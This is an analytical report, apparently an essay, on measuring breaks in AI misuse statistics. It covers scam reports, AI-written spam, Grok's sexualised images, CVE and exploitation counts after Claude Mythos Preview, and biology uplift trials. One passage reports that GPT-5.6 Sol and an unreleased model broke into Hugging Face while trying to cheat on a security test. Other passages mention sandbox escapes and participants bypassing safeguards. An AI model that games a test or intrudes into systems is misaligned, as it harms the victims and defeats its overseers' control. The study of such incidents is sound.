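The redirect from BitcoinAbuse would have added reports in the last four months of the series, which would also exaggerate the growth after the release. The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 may also have prompted more people to report fraud.

Finally, Luu and Samuel say they analysed 281,115 Chainabuse reports, but their fitted weekly values add up to only about 163,000. In an ordinary regression of this kind, the fitted and actual totals must be equal, so either the analysis left out more than 100,000 reports or the description of the data is wrong.

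*Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026) has a similar difficulty. It analysed mobile messaging scams that people had posted on Reddit and found a sharp rise between 2022 and 2023 in scams that ask the victim to reply. The rise coincided with the spread of ChatGPT and similar tools, but also of phishing kits, which are ready-made sets of fraudulent websites and messages. The researchers could not tell how much of the text came from language models.

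The two websites provide good evidence that reports rose around the end of 2022, but only weak evidence that ChatGPT caused an immediate rise in crime.

### AI-written text spread gradually

If researchers can recognise AI-written text, they can measure how quickly people adopted AI. Czuma (2026), in *em—ergence of the em—dash*, counted em-dashes, the long dashes many readers associate with language models, in health research papers on the preprint server medRxiv. The study covers ordinary AI use rather than misuse, but the series is long, the definition never changes, and Czuma registered the analysis plan in advance.

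The study checked whether the Discussion sections of 69,632 papers from 2020 to 2025 contained at least one em-dash. The share that did stayed near 4% through 2023, then rose to 8.0% in 2024 and 20.3% in 2025, reaching 23.5% in the third quarter of 2025. Comparing only the averages before and after ChatGPT's release, 4.2% and 11.6%, could wrongly suggest that the share jumped at the release.

Czuma also fitted an interrupted time series model to the quarterly figures. It showed almost no trend before the release and a steep one afterwards, but it estimated the jump at −0.80. The coefficients appear to be in log-odds, which would mean the share fell from about 4% to 2% when ChatGPT came out, but no such fall occurred. The model allows only one straight line after the release, and a line steep enough to match 2025 has to start too low in 2022. A regression with its changepoint fixed at the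 release can therefore give a misleading answer when the real change comes a year later.

The checks support a real change in how people wrote. When Czuma split pre-ChatGPT papers at a placebo date in June 2021, the share changed by only 0.13 percentage points. Em-dashes hardly increased in acknowledgments and data availability statements, which authors have less reason to polish with AI. Eight words that researchers associate with language models became more common in abstracts over the same period.

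The lag is harder to interpret. A paper can take many months to write, so even an author who adopted ChatGPT immediately might not have posted AI-assisted text until well into 2023. Newer models may also use more em-dashes than the first version of ChatGPT, in which case the series would reflect changes in the models' style as well as the number of people using them.

Spammers can send a message the day they write it, but AI-written spam also increased gradually. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) describes a study by the email security company and researchers at Columbia University and the University of Chicago. They ran AI detectors on unwanted and malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025. They measured how often a detector wrongly flagged human writing by using emails sent before ChatGPT's release, nearly all of which they assumed people had written.

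*Over Half of All Spam Emails Are Now AI-generated* (Greenberg) reports that AI-written spam increased continually from November 2022 to early 2024, then rose sharply in March 2024, about 16 months after ChatGPT's release. A newer model might have caused the sharp rise, or a few large spammers might have switched to AI at the same time. By April 2025, AI was generating an estimated 51% of spam but only 14% of business email compromise attacks, in which a scammer typically asks a senior employee to make a payment.

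Business email compromise probably changed more slowly because writing the email is a small part of the work. The scammer must also choose a target, learn who approves payments and arrange a bank account to receive the money. A language model that writes better English does little to help arrange the bank account.

These figures measure the share of emails written with AI, which can reach 51% without any increase in the amount of spam. Barracuda found that AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors than human-written ones, but were no more urgent. Attackers seemed to use AI to polish their English and test different wordings, while keeping the same tactics.

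The estimate could be too low or too high. The study covered only emails that Barracuda had detected, so if AI helps emails get past filters, the true share is higher. If people's own writing has come to resemble AI text since 2022, the detectors now flag more human writing as AI than they did in the calibration, and the true share is lower.

### Why Grok's effect took days

The surge in sexualised images made with Grok at the end of 2025 was far quicker. The Independent reported that the feature for altering real photographs appeared on 29 December. Two days later, Elon Musk's bikini picture drew attention to it, and Grok's output rose from an average of about 35,000 images a day to about 490,000.

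The image totals weakly suggest that the feature had an effect before Musk's post. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) used a total of 4.6 million images over 11 days from 29 December, while Conger and colleagues counted more than 4.4 million from 31 December to 8 January. If the counts are comparable, Grok made between 60,000 and 110,000 images a day on 29 and 30 December, at least twice the previous week's rate. The daily rate then rose at least fourfold after Musk's post. This calculation is rough, and it would overstate the early rise if the CCDH total included 9 January, the end date given in Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

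The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the CCDH's figures. Of 20,000 randomly sampled images, 12,995 (65%) were sexualised by the CCDH's definition, and 101 of those appeared to show children. Scaled up to all the images, this gives about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Sampling error is about one percentage point either way for the sexualised share, but the number appearing to show children could be anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000.

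What each study counts affects its total more than sampling error does. The CCDH counted images of people in underwear or swimwear, whether or not those people had consented. Conger and colleagues counted only images of women, used a conservative method, and got 1.8 million. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2025) examined another 20,000 images, from 25 December to 1 January, and found that 53% showed people in minimal attire.

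X limited the feature to paying users on 8 January, or 9 January according to The Independent. On 14 January it also restricted edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Futurism quotes X as saying it would also block such images where they are illegal. Conger and colleagues give no total for the days after the first restriction, so readers cannot calculate from their article how far the number of images fell. After the second restriction, Grok ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. An analyst who counted only bikini images would overestimate how much the abuse had fallen.

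Grok could have such a rapid effect because the abuse required only one step. A user replied to a photograph with a short request, and Grok posted the altered picture. Users did not have to install software, pay or find an audience, and the photographs were already on the site. Each public result also showed other users what was possible and how to ask for it. Since the safeguards rarely blocked requests, even a first attempt was likely to succeed.

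Tools for making such images already existed but had reached far fewer people. Conger and colleagues note that MrDeepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual imagery of real people, hosted 43,000 videos at the height of its popularity in 2023. Even by the lower estimate, Grok produced more than 40 times as many sexualised images as that in nine days, though the numbers are not directly comparable because videos take more work than still images.

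### When offenders get access

Few known hacking cases have so far involved the strongest models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including hacking, fraud, surveillance and weapons. Anthropic found that offenders had used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The only case that involved its stronger Fable or Mythos-class models was illicit distillation, which means training another model on their answers without permission.

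Anthropic says that safeguards greatly reduce the ability of Fable and Mythos to perform harmful cyber tasks. But the low number may have other causes. Fewer people may have had access, the models were available for only part of the period, and Anthropic may have missed some misuse. It also chose the most notable and novel cases for publication, so they are not a random sample. Even if 5% of all cases involved the strongest models, a random sample of 30 unrelated cases would have a 21% chance of containing none.

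Over the same period, a new attack method spread without a new model. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen every type of actor it investigated, from state agencies to lone individuals, use the largely automated method of the November 2025 spying campaign. Anyone can now download attack frameworks such as PentAGI, which reproduce much of the software the spies had to build.

The cases show what these offenders could do with models below the top tier. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes an operation, run partly by Chinese undergraduates, that found more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. A group linked to the criminal collective ShinyHunters copied more than 2,100 sets of access tokens from over 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

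Most of the delay here came after the models were available, while offenders built or copied the software around them. A test for a break at the release of Claude Mythos Preview could not detect this change, because the offenders weren't using that model. The release date of an attack framework might be a better date to test. Even with that date, Anthropic's November description of the campaign may have given other groups the idea, and its investigators may have recognised the method more easily once they knew what to look for.

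Offenders who cannot buy access to a model can steal someone else's. Anthropic found that the ShinyHunters affiliates had taken AI access keys from their victims' software suppliers. They used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A stolen key lets an offender use a model as soon as the key's owner can, whatever the offender's location or reputation. It also makes the misuse look like a legitimate customer's activity, which may delay detection.

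Other users may reach a model through an intermediary. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding their customers' requests to Claude and presenting its answers as their own. One customer, probably linked to China's military, submitted surveillance footage of a person being tracked. These customers used Claude without having an Anthropic account or knowing which model had answered them.

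When offenders run open-weight models on their own computers, the developer cannot see their requests, so any resulting abuse will appear only in the records of victims and investigators. Distillation may make capable open-weight models available sooner. CyberScoop reports that operators affiliated with Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to send Claude nearly 3 million requests a day at their peak, in order to train Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba has released many Qwen models with open weights. This case, the only distillation case involving Anthropic's strongest models, could therefore contribute to later misuse that Anthropic cannot observe.

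Restricting a release delays access for most offenders only until another developer offers an equally capable model without the restrictions.

Because groups get access at different times, a single release can cause several small breaks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an abuse desk receives 20 reports a week. Offenders with ordinary accounts cause three more weekly reports from the day of the release, those with stolen keys cause another three from week 6, and those who rely on open-weight models cause another 14 from week 30. The weekly total eventually doubles, but at the release date it rises only from 20 to 23. A CUSUM designed to detect that rise and set to give one false alarm in ten years would take about 17 weeks to detect it, and by then the second group would have started. The largest jump would come seven months after the release, perhaps just after another company had launched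 a model.

### A reversal in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026). The withdrawal looks like a good natural experiment because access ended and resumed on known dates that Anthropic did not choose.

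The withdrawal is almost useless as a reversal test for public records of misuse. Anthropic had found hardly any misuse of its strongest models, so there was little to reverse. Offenders could also switch to Opus or to another company's model.

The withdrawal also lasted only 19 days. A desk that averages 20 independent reports a week would expect about 54 in that time, with a standard deviation of about 7, so reports would have to fall by more than a quarter to stand out clearly from chance. A fall that large would be plausible only if a large share of the abuse reported to the desk depended on these two models.

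Anthropic's internal logs could better test the narrower question of whether offenders switched to Opus, the weaker model, while the other models were unavailable. If the company recorded thousands of harmful requests a day, including blocked ones, 19 days would be long enough to tell. An increase in harmful requests to Opus after 12 June, followed by a decrease after 1 July, would suggest that offenders did switch. Anthropic would have to compare these requests with harmless ones, because ordinary customers also had to switch models. It would also need to apply the same classifiers from May to July, because a change in safeguards when the models returned could make the trend appear to reverse when it hadn't.

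## What changed after Claude Mythos Preview was announced in April 2026?

By November 2026, companies and researchers were publishing about four times as many software vulnerabilities a month as in 2025. The number that attackers are known to have exploited rose later and much less. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview between these two periods, on 7 April. The difference between the trends does not by itself show the model's effect, because the people who publish vulnerabilities and the people who exploit them gained access to such models at different times.

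### Who had access, and when

Anthropic said Mythos Preview could find and exploit vulnerabilities by itself. Through Project Glasswing, it released the model only to trusted partners so that they could fix important software before attackers had an equally capable model.

According to *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a public dataset kept by the research group Epoch AI, defenders were already using Mythos Preview to find bugs before it was announced on 7 April, which may have increased the number of reports in March. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, another model with advanced hacking skills, on 23 April. On 7 May it released a specialised version, GPT-5.5-cyber, and launched its own trusted-partner programme.

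It is harder to establish when attackers gained access to a model this capable. In a July newsletter, *Don't swing at everything* (2026), Cisco's threat intelligence unit, Talos, judged that GPT-5.5 and another OpenAI model, Codex 5.3, performed as well as Claude Mythos Preview or better. Talos also listed GLM-5.2, a powerful open-weight model, as a sign that closed models were no longer the only ones at the frontier. If Talos is right, some attackers could have used a comparable model within weeks of the announcement, and those who depend on open-weight models could have done so by July.

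### Disclosures rose from May

A CVE is a publicly catalogued software vulnerability, usually assigned a number by the maker of the affected product or a security research group. Epoch AI (2026) counted the high- and critical-severity CVEs published by 21 notable organisations, including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Linux. These organisations published about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. Their highest monthly total before the announcement was about 490.

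Epoch's broader dataset covers every organisation that assigns CVEs and runs to the start of December. The table shows it alongside additions to the list of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs) kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted those additions by month.

| Month | CVEs published | High or critical | Added to CISA's list |
|---|---|---|---|
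| 2025 average | 3,983 | 1,634 | 20 |
| January 2026 | 4,275 | 2,035 | 17 |
| February | 4,417 | 1,905 | 28 |
| March | 5,923 | 2,926 | 26 |
| April | 5,649 | 2,561 | 31 |
| May | 6,824 | 3,247 | 21 |
| June | 7,815 | 4,125 | 23 |
| July | 9,756 | 5,421 | 26 |
| August | 12,252 | 7,045 | 31 |
| September | 14,922 | 7,748 | 43 |
| October | 17,001 | 8,492 | 36 |
| November | 17,223 | 7,995 | 42 (to the 27th) |

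The monthly CVE total was slightly lower in April than in March, then grew by about 20% a month and had tripled by October. An interrupted time series regression with the break date fixed at 7 April would therefore show mainly a change in slope.

We would expect this kind of delay because researchers traditionally give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. Many flaws that partners found in April would therefore have appeared in July. Microsoft's monthly security updates fit this pattern. The average before June was about 100 vulnerabilities a month, according to Dontje (2026) in *There's only so much code*. A news report quoted by the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) in *Microsoft's Patching* gives 570 for July and about 620 for August. Dontje counts 975 in September and 1,415 in October.

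Growth almost stopped in November. Dontje expects the numbers to level off and then decline, because the models are mostly finding familiar kinds of flaw in old code, and the amount of old code is limited. Schneier predicted in September that the numbers would keep rising. One month of data is not enough to tell which forecast is right. The fall in high and critical CVEs is partly an artefact of missing severity scores, since 1,493 of November's records had none, compared with 866 of October's.

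Epoch lists several other reasons for caution. The dates show when bugs were published, not when they were found. Companies may have found more bugs partly because more people were looking. Severity scores change after publication, and revisions raised Epoch's figure for the pre-Mythos record from about 440 to 490. Reporting habits also differ. When the Linux project began assigning its own CVEs in February 2024, it catalogued thousands of bug fixes that previously would not have been listed.

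None of these is likely to explain a fourfold rise across the industry, so the break in disclosures is real. It is much less clear how much of it came from Mythos Preview. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), a report from the security company VulnCheck, found that Anthropic had claimed 23,019 findings, of which only 126 had become published CVEs. There were about 10,700 more CVEs in the first half of 2026 than in the previous half-year, so the 126 credited to Anthropic make up about 1% of the increase. All 1,061 CVEs that Garrity could attribute to any AI-assisted discovery would make up about a tenth.

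These shares are certainly too low, because CVE records have no standard label for AI, and a partner that finds a flaw with Mythos Preview can publish it under its own name. The records also cannot separate the effect of Mythos Preview from the effects of GPT-5.5, older models in better software, or a general rush to look for bugs.

### Why this is mainly a break in defenders' work

A new CVE usually means that somebody has found a flaw, which may be decades old, and told the company that can fix it. Attackers have good reason to keep the flaws they find secret, so those flaws enter the catalogue only when somebody else notices them. A fourfold rise in CVEs therefore shows that defenders are finding and reporting more flaws. Schneier calls it a good example of AI helping defenders more than attackers.

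For the same reason, the share of CVEs that attackers exploit is a poor measure of what attackers have gained. Garrity reports that new exploited vulnerabilities fell from 2.7% of new CVEs in the second half of 2023 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the number of flaws attackers start exploiting stays at 80 a month while defenders increase their disclosures from 4,000 a month to 16,000. The share would fall from 2% to 0.5%. Even if attackers doubled their number to 160 a month, the share would still fall to 1%.

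The comparison in *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* has the same weakness. Rosendahl (2026), also of Cisco Talos, found that CVEs had risen 105% from a year earlier, while additions to CISA's list had risen only 37%. Epoch's figures for January to September also show a 105% rise in CVEs, and the monthly counts of CISA's list show a 34% rise in additions. These figures show that exploitation doesn't have to rise in step with disclosure. To learn whether attackers gained anything, we have to compare exploitation with its earlier levels.

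Defenders' work can also help attackers, because a published patch shows where the flaw was, and attackers can then exploit it in systems that have not been patched. Security researchers call a flaw that is already public an n-day. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) describes a flaw that an AI research agent discovered in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers exploited it within four days of disclosure, and five more did so within seven. This was in February 2026, two months before the Mythos announcement.

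### How much did exploitation rise?

The answer depends on whose count is used. The last column of the table gives the range of changes consistent with chance, assuming that each vulnerability became known to be exploited independently of the others.

| Record | Earlier period | Later period | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck's list | About 450, July–December 2025 | 495, January–June 2026 | +10% | −3% to +25% |
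| Google's count | 10.6 a month in 2025 | 17.6 a month, January–August 2026 | +67% | +31% to +112% |
| CISA's list | 224, to 27 November 2025 | 324, to 27 November 2026 | +45% | +22% to +71% |
| CISA entries linked to ransomware | 29, same dates | 28, same dates | −3% | −43% to +62% |

VulnCheck's list is the largest. Its 10% rise could easily be chance, and the data cover less than three months after the announcement. CISA's list is narrower, with 146 additions in the same six months. VulnCheck also runs deliberately vulnerable computers, called canaries, to attract attacks. Attackers used 61 of the 495 flaws against the canaries, and only 12 of those 61 were on CISA's list.

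Garrity found that attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 AI-discovered flaws, or 1.3%, and concluded that such flaws are no more likely to be exploited than others, because the overall figure is 1.4%. But the two percentages aren't comparable. The 1.4% divides the 495 vulnerabilities that became known as exploited in the half-year, many of them published years earlier, by the number of CVEs published in that half-year. At most about 350 of the 495 could have been published in those six months, so the comparable rate is at most about 1.0%. AI-discovered flaws may therefore be somewhat more likely to be exploited than average, but with only 14 cases, their true rate could be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%.

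Google's data make that plausible. Markovic reports that half of the flaws Google's threat group identified as probably AI-discovered allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on someone else's machine. Only 26% of other flaws did. Google's researchers attribute the difference largely to defenders, who point their AI agents at the most sensitive parts of a system.

Garrity also found that the median time from a CVE's publication to evidence of its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), the longer version of the report, suggests that attackers had not become quicker to use new disclosures. In 2025, 38% of exploited flaws were exploited within a month of publication, compared with 39% in 2026. The median fell because more of the rest were between a month and a year old, and fewer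 were older than two years.

Among flaws exploited within a month of publication, though, a larger share were exploited after publication day. In all of 2025, attackers exploited 254 flaws on or before the day of publication and 80 in the month after it, compared with 114 and 75 in the first half of 2026. The annual rate of exploitation in the month after publication nearly doubled, while the rate on or before publication day fell slightly. The 45% growth in CVEs could account for about half of the increase, because attackers had more new flaws to choose from. The rest is what we would expect if AI helped attackers turn patches into attacks, but it is also small enough to be due to chance.

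Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI is measurably changing the pace of exploitation as well as discovery. Google knew of 141 vulnerabilities that attackers exploited between January and August 2026, already more than the 127 in all of 2025. Its researchers think that most of the growth came from n-days. Google's totals support this, since exploited vulnerabilities other than zero-days rose from about 2.6 to 6.6 a month, while zero-days rose from about 8 to 11 a month. Google suggests that attackers may be using language models to analyse patches. Because the 2026 figures are averages over eight months, they cannot show whether the rise began before or after April.

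Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reports on a later period, the third quarter, when the security company Rapid7 tracked 43 newly exploited flaws of high or critical severity. Attackers needed an average of three days from disclosure to exploitation, and 34 of the 43 required neither a password nor any action by the victim. Three days is far less than VulnCheck's 80, probably because Rapid7 tracks mainly serious and recent flaws. Also, a flaw disclosed late in the quarter could enter Rapid7's count only if attackers exploited it quickly.

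AI played an operational role in 8% of the threat reports that Rapid7 followed. In those cases, people still chose the targets and objectives, while AI helped with tactics and execution. The 8% is a minimum, since investigators often cannot tell whether an attacker used AI. Rapid7's Christiaan Beek said that the sharp rise in discovery was real but that a matching rise in exploitation "hasn't materialized".

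### Dating the rise in CISA's list

CISA's list provides the longest monthly series of exploited vulnerabilities that continues into November. If every addition were independent, as a simple Poisson comparison assumes, the difference between 324 and 224 additions would have a standard deviation of √(324 + 224), or about 23. A difference of 100 would then arise by chance about once in 50,000 comparisons.

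That overstates the evidence, because additions often come in groups. CISA listed 22 Cisco flaws in 2026, up from 7, and it added ten flaws on 25 November alone. 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Additions by Month* agrees with KBY's count for every month from January to October in both years, and it also covers earlier years. From 2023 to 2025, the variance of its monthly counts around each year's average was about twice what independent additions would produce. Doubling the variance raises the probability to about one in 400, so the increase is still unlikely to be due to chance.

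But the number of entries added each year was already rising. The list gained 186 in 2024 and 245 in 2025, an increase of 32%. At the same growth rate, it would have gained about 295 in 2026 by 27 November. The actual number is only 29 higher, which is well within the range of chance, so if the 2025 trend continued, there is little need for a new explanation. However, one year of growth is a weak basis for a trend, and additions did not grow between 2023 and 2024.

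The monthly counts don't show the rise starting in April. In the first quarter, before the announcement, CISA added 71 flaws to the list, compared with 73 a year earlier. Cisco Talos' *The Q1 Vulnerability Pulse* (2026) also describes the numbers as roughly in line with 2025. By the end of July, CISA had added 172 flaws that year, compared with 152 by the same point in 2025. The gap then widened quickly. From August to 27 November, CISA added 152 flaws, compared with 72 in the same period of 2025.

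The single jump that best fits the 23 months from January 2025 is at the start of August 2026, when the average rises from 22 a month to 38. Bai's formula gives an interval of about two months either side, which would exclude April, but only if there was a single jump. There are too few data to rule out a gradual rise that began earlier.

An analyst could have monitored the list live from January 2026 with a CUSUM designed to detect a rise from 20 a month to 30, with a guaranteed average of at most one false alarm in ten years. If she had halved each month's contribution to allow for the doubled variance, the sum would have passed its threshold of 4.8 at the end of September. It was last at zero in January, which would suggest that the rise began in February, before the announcement, rather than in August, as another method suggests.

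Even an exact date for a break would not identify its cause. Between April and August, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, comparable open-weight models became available, and Anthropic's strongest models were unavailable for 19 days. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reported another release on 10 November, which is too late to explain a rise in August but could affect the months that follow. Defenders' disclosures are another possible cause, because the surge in patches began in July and gave attackers many more n-days to study.

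CISA's own practices may also have changed. The agency adds a flaw when it has evidence of exploitation, so the date of an entry can be much later than the first attack. In 2026 it directed federal agencies to patch according to risk, and it added a column to the list for flaws that require a forensic investigation. These changes may not affect how many flaws CISA lists, but an analyst would have to check. CISA's decisions have affected the number of new entries before. It added 226 flaws in March 2022, when the list was a few months old and the agency was presumably adding older cases.

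### Have attackers gained little, or are their gains late?

The case for a small gain is that, in the terms used by Rodriguez and colleagues, finding vulnerabilities was not the bottleneck for most attackers. A criminal group needs only enough working flaws to reach its targets and can use the same ones against many victims, as Hinton (2026) explains in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*. About a third of the flaws on CISA's list that Rosendahl examined had CVE numbers from 2025 or earlier. If old flaws still work because victims haven't installed the patches, a larger supply of new ones adds little.

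The models may also leave attackers with a new bottleneck. The software engineer Filippo Valsorda (2026) argues that finding potential flaws is now easy and that the hard part is working out which are real. Maintainers can use their knowledge of the code to do this, while attackers probably face the same backlog without that knowledge.

Talos supports the argument with Microsoft's updates. Attackers had exploited 3 of the 975 flaws patched in September's release and 1 of the 1,415 in October's. This evidence is weaker than it looks because Talos published the October figure on the day of the release, so it includes only flaws that attackers were already using. It leaves out any they exploited after reading the patches, which is where Google sees most of the growth.

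The argument for delayed gains starts from that problem. In VulnCheck's data, 30% of the flaws first identified as exploited in early 2026 had been public for more than a year. Flaws published in autumn 2026 have had only weeks to appear on any list of exploited flaws. Garrity warns that the figures for recent flaws will keep growing, and that it is too early to say whether exploitation will follow disclosure or level off.

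The lists also count distinct flaws, not attacks. If AI let a group use one flaw against 1,000 companies instead of 100, the number of exploited vulnerabilities would not change. The lists also omit attacks that need no new flaw, such as the theft of access tokens from more than 40 companies by the group linked to ShinyHunters. A real break in harm could therefore fail to show up in these series.

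The models may also be able to carry out real attacks. Epoch describes a July incident in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, working with a more capable unreleased model, broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a security test. The two models chained together at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities. Offenders did not have the unreleased model, so the incident does not show what they could do in 2026, but it makes it less likely that the models will never have an effect.

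The two explanations lead to different expectations for 2027. If attackers have gained little, the autumn's additions to CISA's list happened to cluster or resulted from better reporting, and the rate should return to about 25 a month, the average for January to July 2026. Flaws published in 2026 should join the list at an unusually low rate as they age. Disclosures should eventually fall too, as defenders clear the backlog of flaws in old code. Talos points to format string flaws, a type of programming error, as a precedent. Discoveries of them climbed from 2000 to 2005 and then declined.

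If the gains are only delayed, we should see CISA keep adding at least 38 flaws a month, including many published in 2026. Exploitation in the month after publication should keep growing, and AI should play a part in more than 8% of Rapid7's cases. A fall in disclosures would not count against this explanation, because attackers could keep exploiting unpatched systems long after defenders had run out of old bugs to report.

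Six months of data should be enough to tell the two rates apart. At 25 a month, CISA would add 150 flaws by the end of June 2027, and at 38 it would add 228. The difference is about four standard deviations, even with the variance doubled. A high rate could reflect more active attackers or a better-informed CISA. VulnCheck's canaries could help distinguish between these explanations because they are computers that record attacks on themselves, so the data does not depend on reports from victims or agencies. For the counts to be comparable, the company would have to keep the same number and types of machine running throughout.

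## Can uplift studies predict the size of a break?

An uplift study can measure how much a model improves people's success at a harmful task, sometimes before its public release. This helps anticipate a break because the success rate is one of the six factors in a misuse count. But uplift studies don't measure how many offenders will use the model or how often they will try, and their results depend heavily on the task.

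### How an uplift trial works

In an uplift study, researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups that attempt the same task, one with an AI model and the other without. Random assignment should make the groups about equally skilled, so a difference in their results too large to be luck probably comes from the model.

Studies without random assignment have difficulty separating the effect of AI from the effect of skill. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a 72-hour hacking contest in which about 73% of the teams using AI agents solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human-only teams. But the teams chose whether to use AI. If the 120 AI teams were more motivated or more skilled than the other 958, the gap overstates what AI contributed.

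The comparison group usually has the internet but no AI. Anthropic chose the internet because it is the most easily accessible alternative to a language model. Participants do a safe task in place of the real crime, such as writing a plan, carrying out a harmless laboratory procedure or attacking a practice network. The outcome can be a score or the share of people who finish.

Absolute uplift is the success rate with AI minus the success rate without it, and relative uplift is the first rate divided by the second. If 5% of people succeed without AI and 10% with it, the absolute uplift is 5 percentage points and the relative uplift is 2. If AI raises success from 50% to 55%, the absolute uplift is the same but the relative uplift is only 1.1. Some studies report an odds ratio, which is the odds of success with AI divided by the odds without it, where odds are the chance of success divided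 by the chance of failure. The odds ratio can be much larger than the relative uplift. When success rises from 50% to 75%, the relative uplift is 1.5 and the odds ratio is 3.

Most trials are too small to measure modest effects on rare successes. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts about 16 uplift studies, which had a median of 110 participants. If a trial of that size had 55 people in each group and the model raised the success rate from 5% to 10%, the difference would usually not be statistically significant. Researchers would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

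Companies also give the task to the model alone, without a human participant. These tests are cheaper and faster than trials, but they can overstate or understate how much a model helps people. They can overstate it because people may fail to get the model to perform at its best, and understate it because people may catch mistakes that would have stopped the model.

### Large gains on written tasks

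The early trials found little uplift. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, cite 2024 studies by OpenAI and the research institute RAND, which tested written planning and information gathering. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), the RAND trial compared 15 teams and found a difference with a p-value of 0.64. If the models had no effect, a difference at least that large would appear about 64% of the time.

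In 2025, Anthropic reported a much larger effect in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the company's account of how it tested the model. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The average score was 25% in the control group, 42% with Claude Sonnet 4 (a relative uplift of 1.70) and 63% with Opus 4 (a relative uplift of 2.53).

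Anthropic had decided beforehand that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that 5 or more would add significant risk. With a control score of 25%, even perfect plans would have produced an uplift of only 4, so the trial could not have reached the upper threshold. The scores in both groups had a margin of 13 points. If that is a standard deviation, the 95% interval for the uplift runs from about 1.8 to 3.6, which includes the lower threshold. Anthropic concluded that the result was too close to rule out the need for stricter safeguards.

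Every participant's plan contained critical failures, so a score of 63% does not mean a 63% chance of success. Anthropic wrote that it was not sure how uplift in such a test translates into the real world.

The data company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio tested more kinds of task in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). They gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten of them had no science background and answered the questions in six of the eight tests, alternating between working with and without AI. The other 47 had science and programming experience, and typically did one programming or design task each.

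AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but the interval is for an odds ratio. Dividing the two percentages gives a relative uplift of about 3.5. Novices with AI also scored higher than experts without it on three of the four tests with available expert scores.

The models often did even better alone. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, they scored 61%, compared with 42% for novices using AI. AI made no clear difference in one test where all participants had received the key scientific paper, which suggests that much of AI's value elsewhere lay in finding the right information.

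The British institute AISI also found a large effect on written work. Non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a feasible protocol for a virology procedure, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*.

### Smaller gains in the laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial in which novices did physical laboratory work. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, brought in 153 people with little laboratory experience for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that represented the steps of making a virus. All of them had the internet, and half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know who had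 used AI.

Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The relative uplift was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial is consistent with AI greatly reducing completion, greatly increasing it or having no effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without it, and outside forecasters had also expected far more people to finish. With so few successes, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion.

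Other outcomes suggest a modest benefit. Of the people with AI, 69% succeeded at keeping cells alive, compared with 55% of those without. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated a relative uplift of 1.42 for a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that the trial gives "some confidence there was not a large effect".

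Safeguards do not explain why the laboratory result was so much smaller than the written ones. The laboratory trial ran with the blocking classifiers off. Zhang and colleagues left the models' safeguards on, but 90% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting around them.

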